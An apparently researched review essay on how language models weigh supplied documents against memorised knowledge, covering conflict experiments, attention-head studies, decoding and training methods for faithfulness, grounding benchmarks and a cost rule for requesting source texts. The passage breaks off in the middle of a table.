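Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions from memory and explain their answers. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent paragraph supporting a different answer. One paragraph claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and described its royal palace. When the models received two passages that both contradicted their memory, the memorization ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of simple factual questions. It was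 higher for some models on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and reached 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models with swapped names. When they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in the sentence "Washington D.C., USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The models, especially the three commercial ones, mostly resisted such edits. A swapped name leaves behind clues, such as the monument, that point to the original answer. The same models accepted fluent false paragraphs, so the way researchers write the false passage probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

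A much larger comparison supports this. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the passage's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherence may not explain the whole increase. In Pythia 2.8B, putting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler often had the opposite effect in other model families.

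### When the model has support for both answers

Models kept their remembered answers more often when Xie and colleagues gave them one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%, and to about 80% for questions about the most popular subjects. With two passages contradicting the remembered answer and one supporting it, GPT-4 still kept that answer about half the time.

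Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, which seems fair for GPT-4 but less so for ChatGPT. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT's ratio was 43%, so it chose the contradicting passage slightly more often than the supporting one. Passage order also made a large difference to some models. Google's PaLM 2 had a ratio of 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last.

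A similar situation arises when a parent supplies *The Ferry at Low Water* together with the newspaper article that wrongly listed it for sexual content. The article agrees with what the model may have learned in training, but the novel does not. Ideally, the model would point out the disagreement, but models often don't. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models two conflicting passages and counted an answer as fully correct only if it reported both possibilities. When both passages were plausible, Qwen2.5-7B reported both 1.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on a scale that gives partial credit, where always reporting one correct answer and omitting the other would score about 67.

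### The Three Regimes account

Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the earlier studies appear to contradict each other only because they put models in different situations. The paper distinguishes three such situations and predicts what should matter most in each.

| Situation | What the model receives | What should matter most |
|---|---|---|
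| One source (Regime 1) | A passage and a question | How coherent and assertive the passage is |
| Competing answers (Regime 2) | A passage that conflicts with an answer the model has already given or with another passage | How firmly training fixed the fact in the weights |
| Instructed choice (Regime 3) | An instruction to use the passage, or to use its own knowledge | The instruction |

On this account, the experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that supplied only contradicting evidence both belong in the first row, but the quality of their passages differs. Jeripity Venkata's summary of their disagreement does not represent the original results well. It says models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time in one study and followed the passage 96% of the time in the other. The 96% matches the result for ChatGPT on PopQA but not those for the other models or for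 StrategyQA, and the 47% is hard to reconcile with the separate maximums of 20% and 75% that Longpre and colleagues report.

To test the predictions, Jeripity Venkata asked five recent models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Wikipedia page views measured how well known each subject was. In the first test, the model received one false sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. In a third test, on 100 questions, the model received instructions on which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

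| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

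When told to rely only on the document, every model did so essentially every time. Which instruction the models received therefore had a larger effect than anything else in the study. But the instruction to use their own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, so part of the effect may come from that warning.

The middle columns matter for anyone who asks about a document before supplying it. Suppose a parent asks about the sexual content of *The Ferry at Low Water* by title, gets an answer, and then pastes in the novel. The conversation now contains the model's earlier answer. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had previously answered had almost no effect, and it still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, that rate fell to 84.0% across all subjects. But the two messages also differed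 in wording, since only the second announced a disagreement.

The results fit the account fairly well but leave gaps in it. Without any passage, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on many obscure subjects they had no correct answer in memory and it was reasonable to follow the passage. Llama also resisted more on well-known facts when it had only the false sentence, which the account doesn't predict. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the passages, so the prediction for a single source rests on other people's experiments.

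The paper also overstates the danger of false documents in one place. It gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 abandoned well-known facts after answering, but that is its figure for obscure facts. The correct figure for well-known facts is 71.0%, which is still high.

Fouilhé and colleagues found influences that the three situations don't cover. Replacing the question "What is the capital of Poland?" with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points, though neither wording specifies which source to use. The later training that turns a model into an assistant made Ministral models rely on memory more often, by 21 points on average, and Qwen3 models less often, by 13 points.

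Larger models generally relied on memory more in this study too, but a small model may follow the text only because it has no competing answer in memory. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name a single author when asked about books without any conflicting text.

### When following the text is the wrong answer

In a test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it received a plausible passage that contradicted its memory. The prompt told it to "ignore everything given to you" and answer from its own belief, so an answer taken from the passage counted as wrong. The drop therefore means that the model often followed the passage rather than ignoring it.

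The researchers first asked each model a question in several ways to find out which answer it gave consistently. They then wrote or selected three kinds of passage. In one example, a model's consistent answer is that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The first kind of passage agrees with this, the second attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the third attributes them to a dance party. The model had to choose from four answers. GPT-5.2 still scored 71.8% with absurd passages such as the third, so it resisted these far better than it resisted plausible alternatives.

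This test counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's earlier belief, whether or not that belief was true. Each question also had at least two acceptable answers. One asked for the most common occupation in a village where some sources mention fishing and others mention professions such as medicine and engineering. A person might reasonably change their answer after reading a second source. The fall to 33.7% therefore shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to disregard a text when instructed to, but it doesn't show that the model usually gave up a true belief for a false one.

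Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse task, in which the model had to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it matched the model's memory. The same model therefore relied too much on the text when told to ignore it, and too much on memory when told to use only the text. Conflict between the two had little effect on a third task, in which the models had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. This suggests that a model would do better at quoting clause 14 of the bakery's contract than at explaining what the clause means for the bakery, at least when the clause seems implausible.

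### How the choice of judge changes the result

Researchers often use a second language model to mark answers, and that model may also rely on what it remembers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends motor oil for toothache. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The model being tested repeated the passage's advice, including its claim that people can treat most sudden tooth pain at home. GPT-4o was supposed to check only whether the reply agreed with the reference answer, but it marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous.

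*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much such a contradiction can matter. The researchers gave nine open-weight models short lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to turn each list into sentences. Some lists were true. In others, the researchers had substituted real but incorrect names, dates and places, or invented ones. AI judges then rated, from 1 to 5, how faithfully the sentences reproduced each list.

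With Kimi K3 as the judge, sentences based on false lists scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro judging the same sentences, the difference was 0.177 points. The researchers trusted Kimi more because its ratings agreed much better with human ones. On 108 examples not used to tune the judges' instructions, agreement was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect.

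Even the 0.049 may not reflect the writing models' behaviour. Kimi's scores were higher than human raters' by 0.35 points for true lists and by 0.16 for false ones. The 0.19-point difference between those two errors is larger than the penalty Kimi gave for false information.

Models sometimes corrected the input, even though the average was small. When Llama 4 Scout received a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the historically correct year, 1620. If one sentence in 80 fell from a score of 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.05. That error rate might be tolerable in a tourist brochure but not in a contract summary, where a single "corrected" date could cause someone to lose a right to cancel.

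The models also often failed to recognize false information. When asked to classify the lists as true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the smallest were close to chance. But disbelieving a list doesn't seem to have made the models much less faithful to it. The medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to lists they had classified as false than to those they had classified as true. Restating a list is also close to copying, and Sun and colleagues found that conflict with memory barely affects copying. Models could make more errors when they have to draw conclusions from information they disbelieve.

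### Attention heads that favour memory or text

Part of the competition between the two sources takes place in a model's *attention heads*, small components that pass information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied this in two older models, GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 such heads, and GPT-J. A typical input stated that the capital of France was Rome and then asked for the capital of France. The process appears to run as follows:

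1. Early layers of the network add information to the words in the input, so that "France" carries associations such as Paris.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads pass the question's content to the last position in the input, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In later layers, some heads bring in "Paris" from the associations with France, while others copy "Rome" from the passage.

Jin and colleagues call the two groups in the last step *memory heads* and *context heads*. To test the idea, they blocked the connections from the last position to particular words. When a model was about to give the remembered answer, blocking the connection to the false capital made that answer more likely, while blocking the connection to the country in the passage made it less likely. In a further test on eight models, removing context heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%,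 and removing memory heads raised the average use of the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Later work shows that a head doesn't always favour the same source. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with both swapped names and coherent false passages. With a swapped name, they identified the four heads whose individual removal most raised the probability of the passage's answer, by 11 to 18 percentage points. With a coherent false passage, removing one of these four heads lowered that probability by 13 points, and removing another lowered it by 17.

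The effects of removing several heads did not simply add up either. When the model read coherent false passages, it gave the remembered answer a probability of 3%. This rose to 24% when the researchers removed the three most effective heads, but only to 14% when they removed ten. A head's effect probably depends on what it receives from earlier parts of the network. This may help explain why small changes in a passage or question can reverse the outcome, though nobody has shown that the same is true of the much larger commercial models.

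Steering a model by changing its internals also doesn't prove that the model ordinarily chooses between sources that way. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments left this open. It examines whether a claim's stated authority affects which source a model follows, and whether the internal patterns associated with authority contribute to the choice.

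### When only the author's label changes

What a model associates with an author can affect its verdict even when nothing it remembers contradicts the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing only what models were told about who wrote a text. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition they were told nothing about the author, and in others they were told the author was a person, someone from China, France or the United States, or an AI model.

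Without a label, average agreement was above 90 on a scale of 0 to 100 for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the scores of all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international relations, its scores fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. The drops for o3-mini and Mistral were much smaller, and Mistral's could have been due to chance.

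Scores for some individual statements changed much more. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Grok 2's score for a defence of publicly funded health care fell from 95 to 0 when the author was described as American. The models' explanations cited a mismatch between the statements and the official position or health system of the author's country. Germani and Spitale infer that the models treated a government's position as its people's likely view and scored the statements against it.

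The models may therefore have scored whether such a person would plausibly hold this view instead. That would be less like simple prejudice, but the score would still be useless as a judgment of the text. A novel by a Chinese dissident could score lower for opinions that a reader would find unremarkable from an author with no stated nationality.

Labels don't always have large effects. The researchers saw no clear effect of the Chinese label on environmental topics, and telling the models that an AI had written a statement changed the average by less than one point. In peer review, a later test of prestigious affiliations found no effect on scores. The study's models are from early 2025 or before, and its labels were general descriptions instead of named authors with reputations. A model might react more strongly to the name of a novelist whose books have been repeatedly challenged, but the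 study can't show how much.

### From one sentence to a whole book

Real documents differ from the passages in these experiments in ways that could make models either more or less likely to follow the text. Augenstein reports that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject supplied text, because direct contradictions are rarer in the documents that search systems find. A published novel or a signed contract also has none of the clumsy edits that made models less likely to accept swapped names. But Augenstein's group found that models were less faithful to long texts, and a novel is far longer than a passage in a typical conflict experiment.

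The material around a fact may matter as well as the length. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Pythia models followed a false statement about one country's capital less often when sentences about other capitals separated it from the question. The effect grew as the researchers added more of these sentences, up to about 1,000 tokens. A novel is a hundred times as long, but it repeats its main facts, which should make them harder to miss. A model is therefore unlikely to get Tess's age wrong if *The Ferry at Low Water* mentions it in every other chapter. It is more likely to make a mistake about the grandfather's suicide attempt, which takes up only four pages.

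The larger difference is that these experiments always supplied a sentence that contradicted the model's memory. No sentence in *The Ferry at Low Water* states that the book has no sexual content. If a model has learned otherwise from the mistaken list, only the absence of such a scene from all forty chapters can correct it. A model could accept every sentence in the novel and still repeat the false claim, because no single page contradicts it. The near-perfect rates at which models accept a false film director are therefore weak evidence of how they would judge this novel.

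A contract resembles the experiments more closely, since clause 14 of the bakery's contract states a limit of one month's fees. A model given that clause will probably report the limit correctly, even though twelve months is more common. The outcome is less certain for laws. Augenstein's group found that supplied text was less likely to override facts that change regularly than facts that never change, which suggests that a model might rely on its memory of a frequently amended statute even when given the current version. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, an online database, and found no comparable effect, but those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

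Famous books present a different risk. A model has had many chances to learn their plots, and the tests on well-known subjects suggest that it will stick more firmly to what it has learned once it has given an answer. This seldom matters with the standard edition, because memory and text agree. With an abridged edition or an adaptation, however, the model may describe a scene that the supplied copy leaves out.

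## What makes a model keep to the supplied text?

A clearly worded request is usually enough to keep a current model to the text when it is asked for a single fact from a short passage. Developers can also change how a model chooses each word, or train it to prefer answers that the text supports. These methods help less with long documents and overall judgements. A model that follows its documents closely will also repeat their mistakes.

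### Asking what the text says

A model can answer "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" from memory, but it needs Bob's statement to answer who runs Twitter in Bob's opinion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, used this difference to try to get models to answer from passages with altered facts. They presented each passage as a statement by a narrator called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. They also tried adding "based on the given text" to the question and giving the model worked examples first. The table shows the memorization ratio of GPT-3.5 on questions it could answer correctly without a passage.

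| Request | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion, plus an instruction to read the passage | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The choice of examples mattered even more than the wording. Ordinary examples made the model rely more on memory, presumably because memory and the passage agree, so either one gives the right answer. When the examples contain altered facts, only the passage gives the right answer.

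Special wording can help less with newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always accepted a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests without it. An instruction to rely only on the document is probably most useful when the conversation already contains the model's own answer from memory. A parent who has pasted in *The Ferry at Low Water* could also ask what happens to the grandfather "in the text above" without naming the book, because the title may lead the model to use what it learned from the mistaken list.

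### Quotations before a verdict

Another approach is to have the model copy out the relevant passages before it answers. This puts the evidence close to the answer in the context window, and the user can look up the passages in the document.

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes an early test using a US government document published after the model's training data ended. The company split the document into pieces, had Claude write multiple-choice questions about them, and randomly recombined the pieces into texts of at least 70,000 tokens. Asking Claude 2 to quote from the text before answering, and giving it sample questions with answers, raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%. That is about a third fewer errors, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the samples. With the smaller Claude Instant, quotations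 helped in every direct comparison, although combining them with samples could lower accuracy on material at the very end of the text.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had models recite the relevant passages of a document, then answer a new request that contained only those passages and the question. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy with 32,000-token inputs from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder of two question sets. On the easier set, its accuracy did not change at the longest input, 128,000 tokens. A small Mistral model's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays.

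The second step can't recover a passage that the first step missed. Du and colleagues left open-weight models out of the GPT-4o comparison because failed recitations lowered those models' scores.

All these models are old. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends placing a long document before the question and asking for quotations first, but it gives no measured gain for either. An earlier version put the benefit of asking the question last at up to 30%. Quotations are still worth requesting because a person can check them, but it is unclear how much they improve the latest models' accuracy.

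Quotation-first prompting is part of a wider practice of using prompts, instead of changing the model, to get answers that cite evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on such answers, found that 78% of studies took this approach. One technique it lists, chain-of-quote prompting, ties each step of the reasoning to a quotation. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a stricter system for questions about research papers. Its prompt tells the model to return only word-for-word passages, and an empty list for any paper that contains nothing relevant. Software can check these passages against the source, but users have to draw their own conclusions from them.

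Asking a model for quotations works better for some questions than others. If it finds no passages about a suicide attempt, that doesn't prove the novel doesn't contain one, and a request for a book's most objectionable passages will produce the kind of excerpts that misled some school committees. A parent who wants a verdict on *The Ferry at Low Water* should also ask for passages that show how the story treats the grandfather's attempt and what follows from it.

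### Adjusting the choice of each word

*Context-aware decoding* acts while the model is writing. The ConSens score described earlier measures how much a text changes the probability of an answer, and this method uses the same comparison to change the answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran a model twice for each word, once with the text and once without it, and gave extra weight to the words that the text had made more likely:

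adjusted probability ∝ p(with text)^(1 + *a*) / p(without text)^*a*

The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. At *a* = 0 the model writes as usual, and a larger *a* counts more heavily against memory.

Suppose a model that has only the question gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2. The text supports B and brings both to 0.5, so the model is undecided. With *a* = 1, the calculation is:

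- A: 0.5² / 0.8 = 0.3125
- B: 0.5² / 0.2 = 1.25

Dividing each by their sum, 1.5625, gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. The text alone had moved the model only halfway to these probabilities, and the adjustment moves it the rest of the way.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose passages had swapped names. LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method, a large gain that still left it failing on most questions. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained on the original questions, improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the swapped passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones.

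The method can amplify an error because it favours whatever the text made more likely, even if the text is false or weak evidence. Suppose that, from memory, the model gives the correct answer A a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer B 0.1. A newspaper article that mentions the subject only in passing shifts these to 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary decoding would still favour A. With *a* = 1, A gets 0.7² / 0.9 ≈ 0.54 and B gets 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9, so after normalising, B becomes the more likely answer at about 62%.

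Later variants try to limit this damage. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) aims to prevent losses where ordinary decoding was already adequate, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another version of the same comparison. All of these methods need the model's probabilities for every possible next word, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't apply them. They also wouldn't help much if a model has overlooked chapter 31, because there is almost nothing to amplify when the scene barely changes the probability of the word "suitable".

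### Rewarding supported answers

Training can make a model more faithful to the supplied text without a special prompt or a second run. *Context-DPO* (2024) used passages with altered facts and paired two answers to each question, a faithful one based on the passage and a "stubborn" one based on the real facts. This trained the model to favor the faithful answer. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. It used artificial passages, including some that went against common sense and others that were inconsistent.

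These methods need answers prepared in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead bases the reward on whether the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Adding this reward to training on ordinary reading exercises improved results on a separate test with false passages, even though the training had included no such passages.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less faithful to the supplied text. Xu and colleagues compared rewards for three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, and measured faithfulness by having other models judge how well the text supported each step of the reasoning. Rewarding only correct answers raised the smallest model's score on one task from 17.7 to 39.1 but lowered its faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6. When they also rewarded faithful steps, the task score reached 40.1 and faithfulness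 74.6. This addition raised the middle-sized model's faithfulness by only one point, so the benefit for a leading model could be small. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that rewarding faithful steps raised the accuracy of small reasoning models, by 7.29% on average.

A faithful model should also abstain when the text doesn't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains for this by pairing each question with one passage that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. With the insufficient passage, the model is rewarded for abstaining and penalized for answering. With the sufficient passage, a correct answer earns the highest reward, but a wrong answer still earns more than "I don't know". This discourages needless abstention, but it also rewards guessing, much like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

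### Exposing the conflict

Instead of always favouring the text, a system can detect a disagreement and decide each case separately. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built such an add-on for systems that search for documents before answering. It calculates three numbers:

1. how closely the document matches the subject of the question
2. how consistent the two are on the facts
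3. how likely the model is to know the answer without the document

The add-on converts these numbers into extra input that steers the model's answer. On a set of artificial conflicts, the add-on scored 84.3 at detecting conflicts, compared with 71.2 for a plain prompt, where 100 means no missed conflicts and no false alarms. The model replaced its remembered answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third number was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

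It is hard to tell whether the add-on makes the final answers less likely to follow misleading documents. According to the abstract, false documents overrode the model's correct knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often with the add-on. But in the results table, a measure marked "lower is better" rises from 19.5 with a plain prompt to 61.9 with the add-on for one model and question set, so either the label or the claim must be wrong. The add-on did improve accuracy on ordinary questions with one web page as the source. The smaller Llama model scored 54.8% with it and 51.2% with the best of three rival methods.

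Ye and colleagues conclude from their results that a model should trust memory when the third number exceeds 0.7 and otherwise examine the text. This rule may work for trivia but would be bad for contracts. A model might be highly confident that software suppliers limit their liability to twelve months' fees, and the rule would then have it trust memory when it needs to follow clause 14 of the bakery's contract. The numbers also show the conflict mainly to developers, not to the person reading the answer.

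### Scoring a long answer against its document

Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding tests whether models keep to a document when they write at length. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced it, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the second version, which has the same tasks but new judges. A test runs as follows:

1. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document.
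2. Two judging models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately check whether the document supports every claim in the reply. One unsupported claim fails the whole reply.
3. The judges also fail replies that don't properly address the request, such as a "summary" which mentions only that a company faced challenges.
4. The final score is the share of replies that pass, averaged over the two judges.

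The second column of figures comes from the same project's closed-book test of factual recall.

| Model | Keeping to a document | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

In scores from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than its predecessor but kept to documents slightly less well, so a model that knows more isn't necessarily more faithful to the text. According to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluation, GPT-5.2 led in March 2026 with 76.17%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a higher score, 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the two aren't comparable because the benchmark's first version used different judges.

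A score of 74% can occur when only 1.5% of claims are unsupported, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole reply. If a reply makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, the reply passes about 74% of the time (0.985²⁰).

The judges also make mistakes. On 320 replies that people had rated too, the Gemini judge agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People approved about 79% of those replies, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with them about 79% of the time while catching no unsupported claims. The researchers chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to approvals and rejections. Even so, a lead of two or three points on this benchmark is little evidence that one model is better than another.

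The test's larger gap is that it can miss omissions. A summary of *The Ferry at Low Water* could describe Tess, the ferry and the river accurately and in detail but leave out the suicide attempt. It would contain no unsupported claims, and the check in step 3, which catches vague summaries, could miss it.

The benchmark doesn't test overall judgement either. Its creators told the task writers to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, an analysis of tone or an interpretation of the author's intent. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the most common tasks were finding facts (31.6%) and finding and summarizing information (29.7%). A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge whether a novel suits a twelve-year-old or whether a paper's methods support its conclusion.

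### Long documents

Parts of a book can have little influence on a model's answer even when the whole book fits in the context window. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 1,452 questions about reports, manuals and research papers. They gave each model the question alone, with the whole document, or with only the pages that contain the answer. Xia's recovered share, calculated here from the *VELD-QA* scores, measures how much of the possible gain a model kept when given the whole document.

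| Model | Question only | Whole document | Right pages only | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 79.1% | 81.7% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 75.4% | 80.2% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 28.2% | 39.1% | 55% |

The newest models lose much less than the older ones, but the table probably makes working from whole documents look easier than it is. About a third of the questions in the full collection concern single-page documents, for which the last two conditions supply the same page. Sourati and colleagues also split any document longer than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings, so the test doesn't measure how well a model uses hundreds of pages at once. If a novel is split this way, the notes on one batch may leave out a four-page scene before the model considers the whole book.

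Researchers disagree about why models perform worse on long inputs. Du and colleagues argue that length alone hurts performance. They placed about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank space, and when they hid the filler from the model but kept the same distance between the facts and the question. GPT-4o was much less sensitive, losing one point on the same general-knowledge questions with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

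Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that competing content, rather than length, makes models fail to retrieve facts from the supplied text. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and asked five small models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler was made of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, it was right 11% to 21% of the time at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

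The second result is weaker than it looks, because at the greatest length the input contained about 50 rival codes for the river on average. Nothing marked which one Liu counted as correct, so no reader could have done well. Similar sentences about other things did little harm in the shorter inputs, where Liu could measure their effect separately.

Liu has a better case against the hidden-filler experiment. Hiding neutral filler lowered Qwen's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. The unnatural gap left by the hidden text seems to cause the loss, so the experiment can't show the effect of ordinary length. But for inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, Liu tested visible filler only when the model had to look up a single fact, and accepts that length may still impair reasoning.

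For a verdict, the gap between reciting a text and reasoning from it matters most. A model might quote the grandfather's attempt correctly when asked about it and still give it little weight when judging all forty chapters. Someone who needs more than a rough opinion could ask about each chapter separately, request quotations, and only then ask for an overall view. This takes longer, but it makes an ignored chapter easier to notice.

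### Reporting and endorsing

Under most of these remedies, a false answer counts as a success if the document contains it. When Zhou and colleagues altered a fact in a passage, they counted the altered fact as the faithful answer. A model trained to follow its text regardless of truth will treat a forged report like a genuine one, and a summary of a nonsensical document can get a perfect FACTS score.

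Much of the danger comes from answers that leave out the source. "The paper reports that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah" is a true statement about a retracted paper. Without "the paper reports that", the sentence repeats a claim based on a forged fossil. The Bob wording keeps the report separate from the claim, since someone can report Bob's opinion without sharing it. Leaving out the source rarely causes difficulty with a novel, because readers don't take a Tower Bridge in the London of 1850 as a historical claim. But readers of a paper or a company report usually want to know both what it claims and whether the claim is true.

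*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a judging model to take these questions in order. The model first assesses whether the source supports each sentence of an answer, then reasons about the sentence and decides whether it is correct. It can therefore judge a sentence incorrect even when the source supports it. A user can ask an ordinary chatbot to separate the questions in the same way, by first summarizing the document's claims, with quotations, and then listing the claims it has reason to doubt. The summary needs only the document, but the list also draws on the model's memory or on other sources, so the user should check those doubts as well.

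## When should a model insist on seeing the source?

A model should ask for a document when having the text would prevent enough serious mistakes to justify the trouble of getting it. The model therefore has to estimate how often it would be wrong without the text, and it tends to underestimate this when the title is familiar. Courts have a similar problem with witnesses who feel sure they remember a document, and American courts handle it with a fixed rule that has a few exceptions.

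### A rule for asking

Suppose someone wants a verdict on a document and the model has only the title. The choice between asking and answering depends on five quantities:

- *e*₁, the chance that the verdict is wrong without the text
- *e*₂, the chance that it is wrong with the text
- *L*, the cost of a wrong verdict
- *C*, the cost of asking, including the delay and the work of finding a copy
- *q*, the chance that asking produces the text

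Answering at once has an expected cost of *e*₁*L*. Asking always costs *C*. If the text arrives, the expected cost of error falls to *e*₂*L*, and if it doesn't, the model answers from memory after all. The total is

*C* + *q e*₂*L* + (1 − *q*) *e*₁*L*

This is lower than *e*₁*L* whenever

*q*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)*L* > *C*

The difference *e*₁ − *e*₂ is the text gain from closed-book and open-book tests, measured in errors avoided. A high error rate alone doesn't justify asking for the text, because the text may not lower it. For example, an old PDF won't show whether a journal has since retracted the paper, so the model should ask for the retraction notice instead.

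Suppose two people ask a model about an invented novel, *The Ferry at Low Water*. A school librarian wants to know whether it contains a sex act, and will remove it if the answer is yes. A reader wants to know whether it would suit a rainy weekend. Assume, for illustration, that on both questions the model would be wrong 20% of the time without the text and 5% of the time with it.

| | Removing the book | Choosing a weekend novel |
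|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the text (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Errors avoided (*e*₁ − *e*₂) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
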